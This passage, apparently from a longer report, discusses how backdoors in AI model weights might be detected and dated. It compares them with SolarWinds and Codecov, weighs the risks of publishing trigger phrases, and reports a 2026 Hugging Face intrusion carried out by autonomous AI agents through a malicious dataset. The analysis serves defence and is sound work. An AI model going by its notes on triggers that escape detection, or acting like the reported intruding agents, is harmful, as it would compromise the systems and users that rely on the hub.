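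Copies that inherit the compromise add users, which should shorten the wait in the open case. The effect is probably smaller than the number of added users would imply, because reports about separate copies go to separate pages. In the triggered case, the added users hardly matter. Even if every copy had as many users as the original, the average wait would only fall from 274,000 years to about 80,000.

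### Searching old records after a discovery

Once someone recognises a compromise, other victims can search their existing records for its known traces, such as the address that the malicious code contacts or the hash of the altered file. Security specialists call these traces indicators of compromise. The search can reveal evidence in log entries that seemed unimportant when they were recorded months earlier.

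Unit 42 searched its DNS logs in this way after the SolarWinds disclosure. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, offered assessments to other companies, and more than 600 asked for one within four days. Unit 42 also came across a sample of the attackers' later malware that contacted a domain nobody had reported, which gave everyone another name to search for. Domain records suggested that the attackers had taken control of the main domain on 6 December 2019, more than two months before the malicious build.

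An organisation without network logs could look for the attackers' later activity instead. Cybersecurity Help's *FireEye shares details on SolarWinds hacking techniques* describes comparing cloud logins with the records of the organisation's own login server, since a forged login appears only among the cloud logins. FireEye also released a free auditing tool.

The speed of such a search depends on when the finder publishes the traces. According to CISA, on 29 April 2021, four weeks after recognizing the compromise, Codecov released indicators of compromise and a partial list of the environment variables the attacker had probably taken. If nobody publishes the traces, infections can continue. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks* used an internet provider's records of DNS queries to look for victims of known malware. Queries for a domain used by one malicious package, AndroidAudioRecorder,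 continued until September 2019, although the package had been removed in December 2018. Nobody had issued a public advisory, so victims may not have known they were infected.

For weights, the available traces are different:

| Trace | What people could search | What the search would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the altered file | downloaded files and hub listings | compressed and fine-tuned copies |
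| Trigger | stored inputs; any copy of the model, by typing it in | triggers that are conditions rather than phrases |
| Planted output | stored answers, and code or documents made from them | outputs that resemble ordinary mistakes |

The hash is the easiest to use but the least complete, because each of the 2.4 compressed copies has its own hash. Someone would have to list every hash, and the list would miss private copies.

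A known trigger makes a compromised model much easier to find, because anyone can type it into the model they run, including a compressed or fine-tuned copy under another name, and see whether the behaviour appears. Unlike the search after SolarWinds, this test doesn't need old logs, because the backdoor is still in the file and can't have deleted its traces. A negative result is weaker evidence that a fine-tuned copy is clean, since that copy may respond to a slightly different phrase.

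But publishing the trigger phrase would also let other attackers use it against companies that hadn't yet replaced the model. Publishing the SolarWinds domain carried less of this risk. Microsoft and its partners seized the domain on 15 December 2020 and used it to send the backdoor a command to shut itself down. Nobody can shut down a set of weights this way, because the weights don't contact a server. A hub could reduce the danger by testing its own copies and warning their owners before the phrase became public.

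In July 2026, the model hub Hugging Face had to check whether an intruder had tampered with the models and software it distributes. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure through a malicious dataset and collected cloud credentials. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, in hours instead of the usual days. It reported that its software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were "verified clean", and that there was "no evidence of tampering" with the public models and datasets.

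The difference in wording may mean nothing, as companies often use both phrases, but it does match the fact that models are harder to check than packages. Hugging Face makes its own packages and can compare them with their source, whereas other people made the millions of models and only they could say for certain what the files should contain. An intact log of who wrote to the storage would largely settle whether anyone tampered with the models during the period it covers.

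### Dating the compromise

Someone who finds a backdoor in a model will want to know when it arrived, because that determines which answers and copies are suspect. If the hub has kept earlier versions, the examiner can test them with the trigger. If there are 16 versions and the latest is known to be bad, testing the eighth shows which half contains the first bad one, and four tests are enough to find it. The dwell time starts on the date that version was released.

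If even the first published version responds to the trigger, the tampering happened before publication. Only the maker can look further back, by testing copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. SolarWinds revised its date for the attackers' first access months after the breach was discovered, and a model maker could easily have to do the same.

The upload history shows when each version appeared and under which account, but an intruder who controls the account may be able to alter or delete parts of it. This makes hashes that users saved when they downloaded the file more trustworthy. If those hashes show that one user downloaded a clean file on 3 March and another downloaded an altered one on 10 March, the swap happened between those dates, even if the hub's history shows otherwise.

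Outsiders can't compare the files of a hosted model, so they have to rely on stored answers. OpenAI could trace the rise of the goblins by counting the word in past conversations. A customer who had sent the same test prompts every hour, as Chauvin and colleagues did, would have a dated list of changes and could check whether any of them fits the suspected compromise. Stored answers give only the latest possible starting date, since the behaviour may have been there for months before anyone typed the trigger. If the operator deletes conversations after 30 days, the search can't go back further than that.
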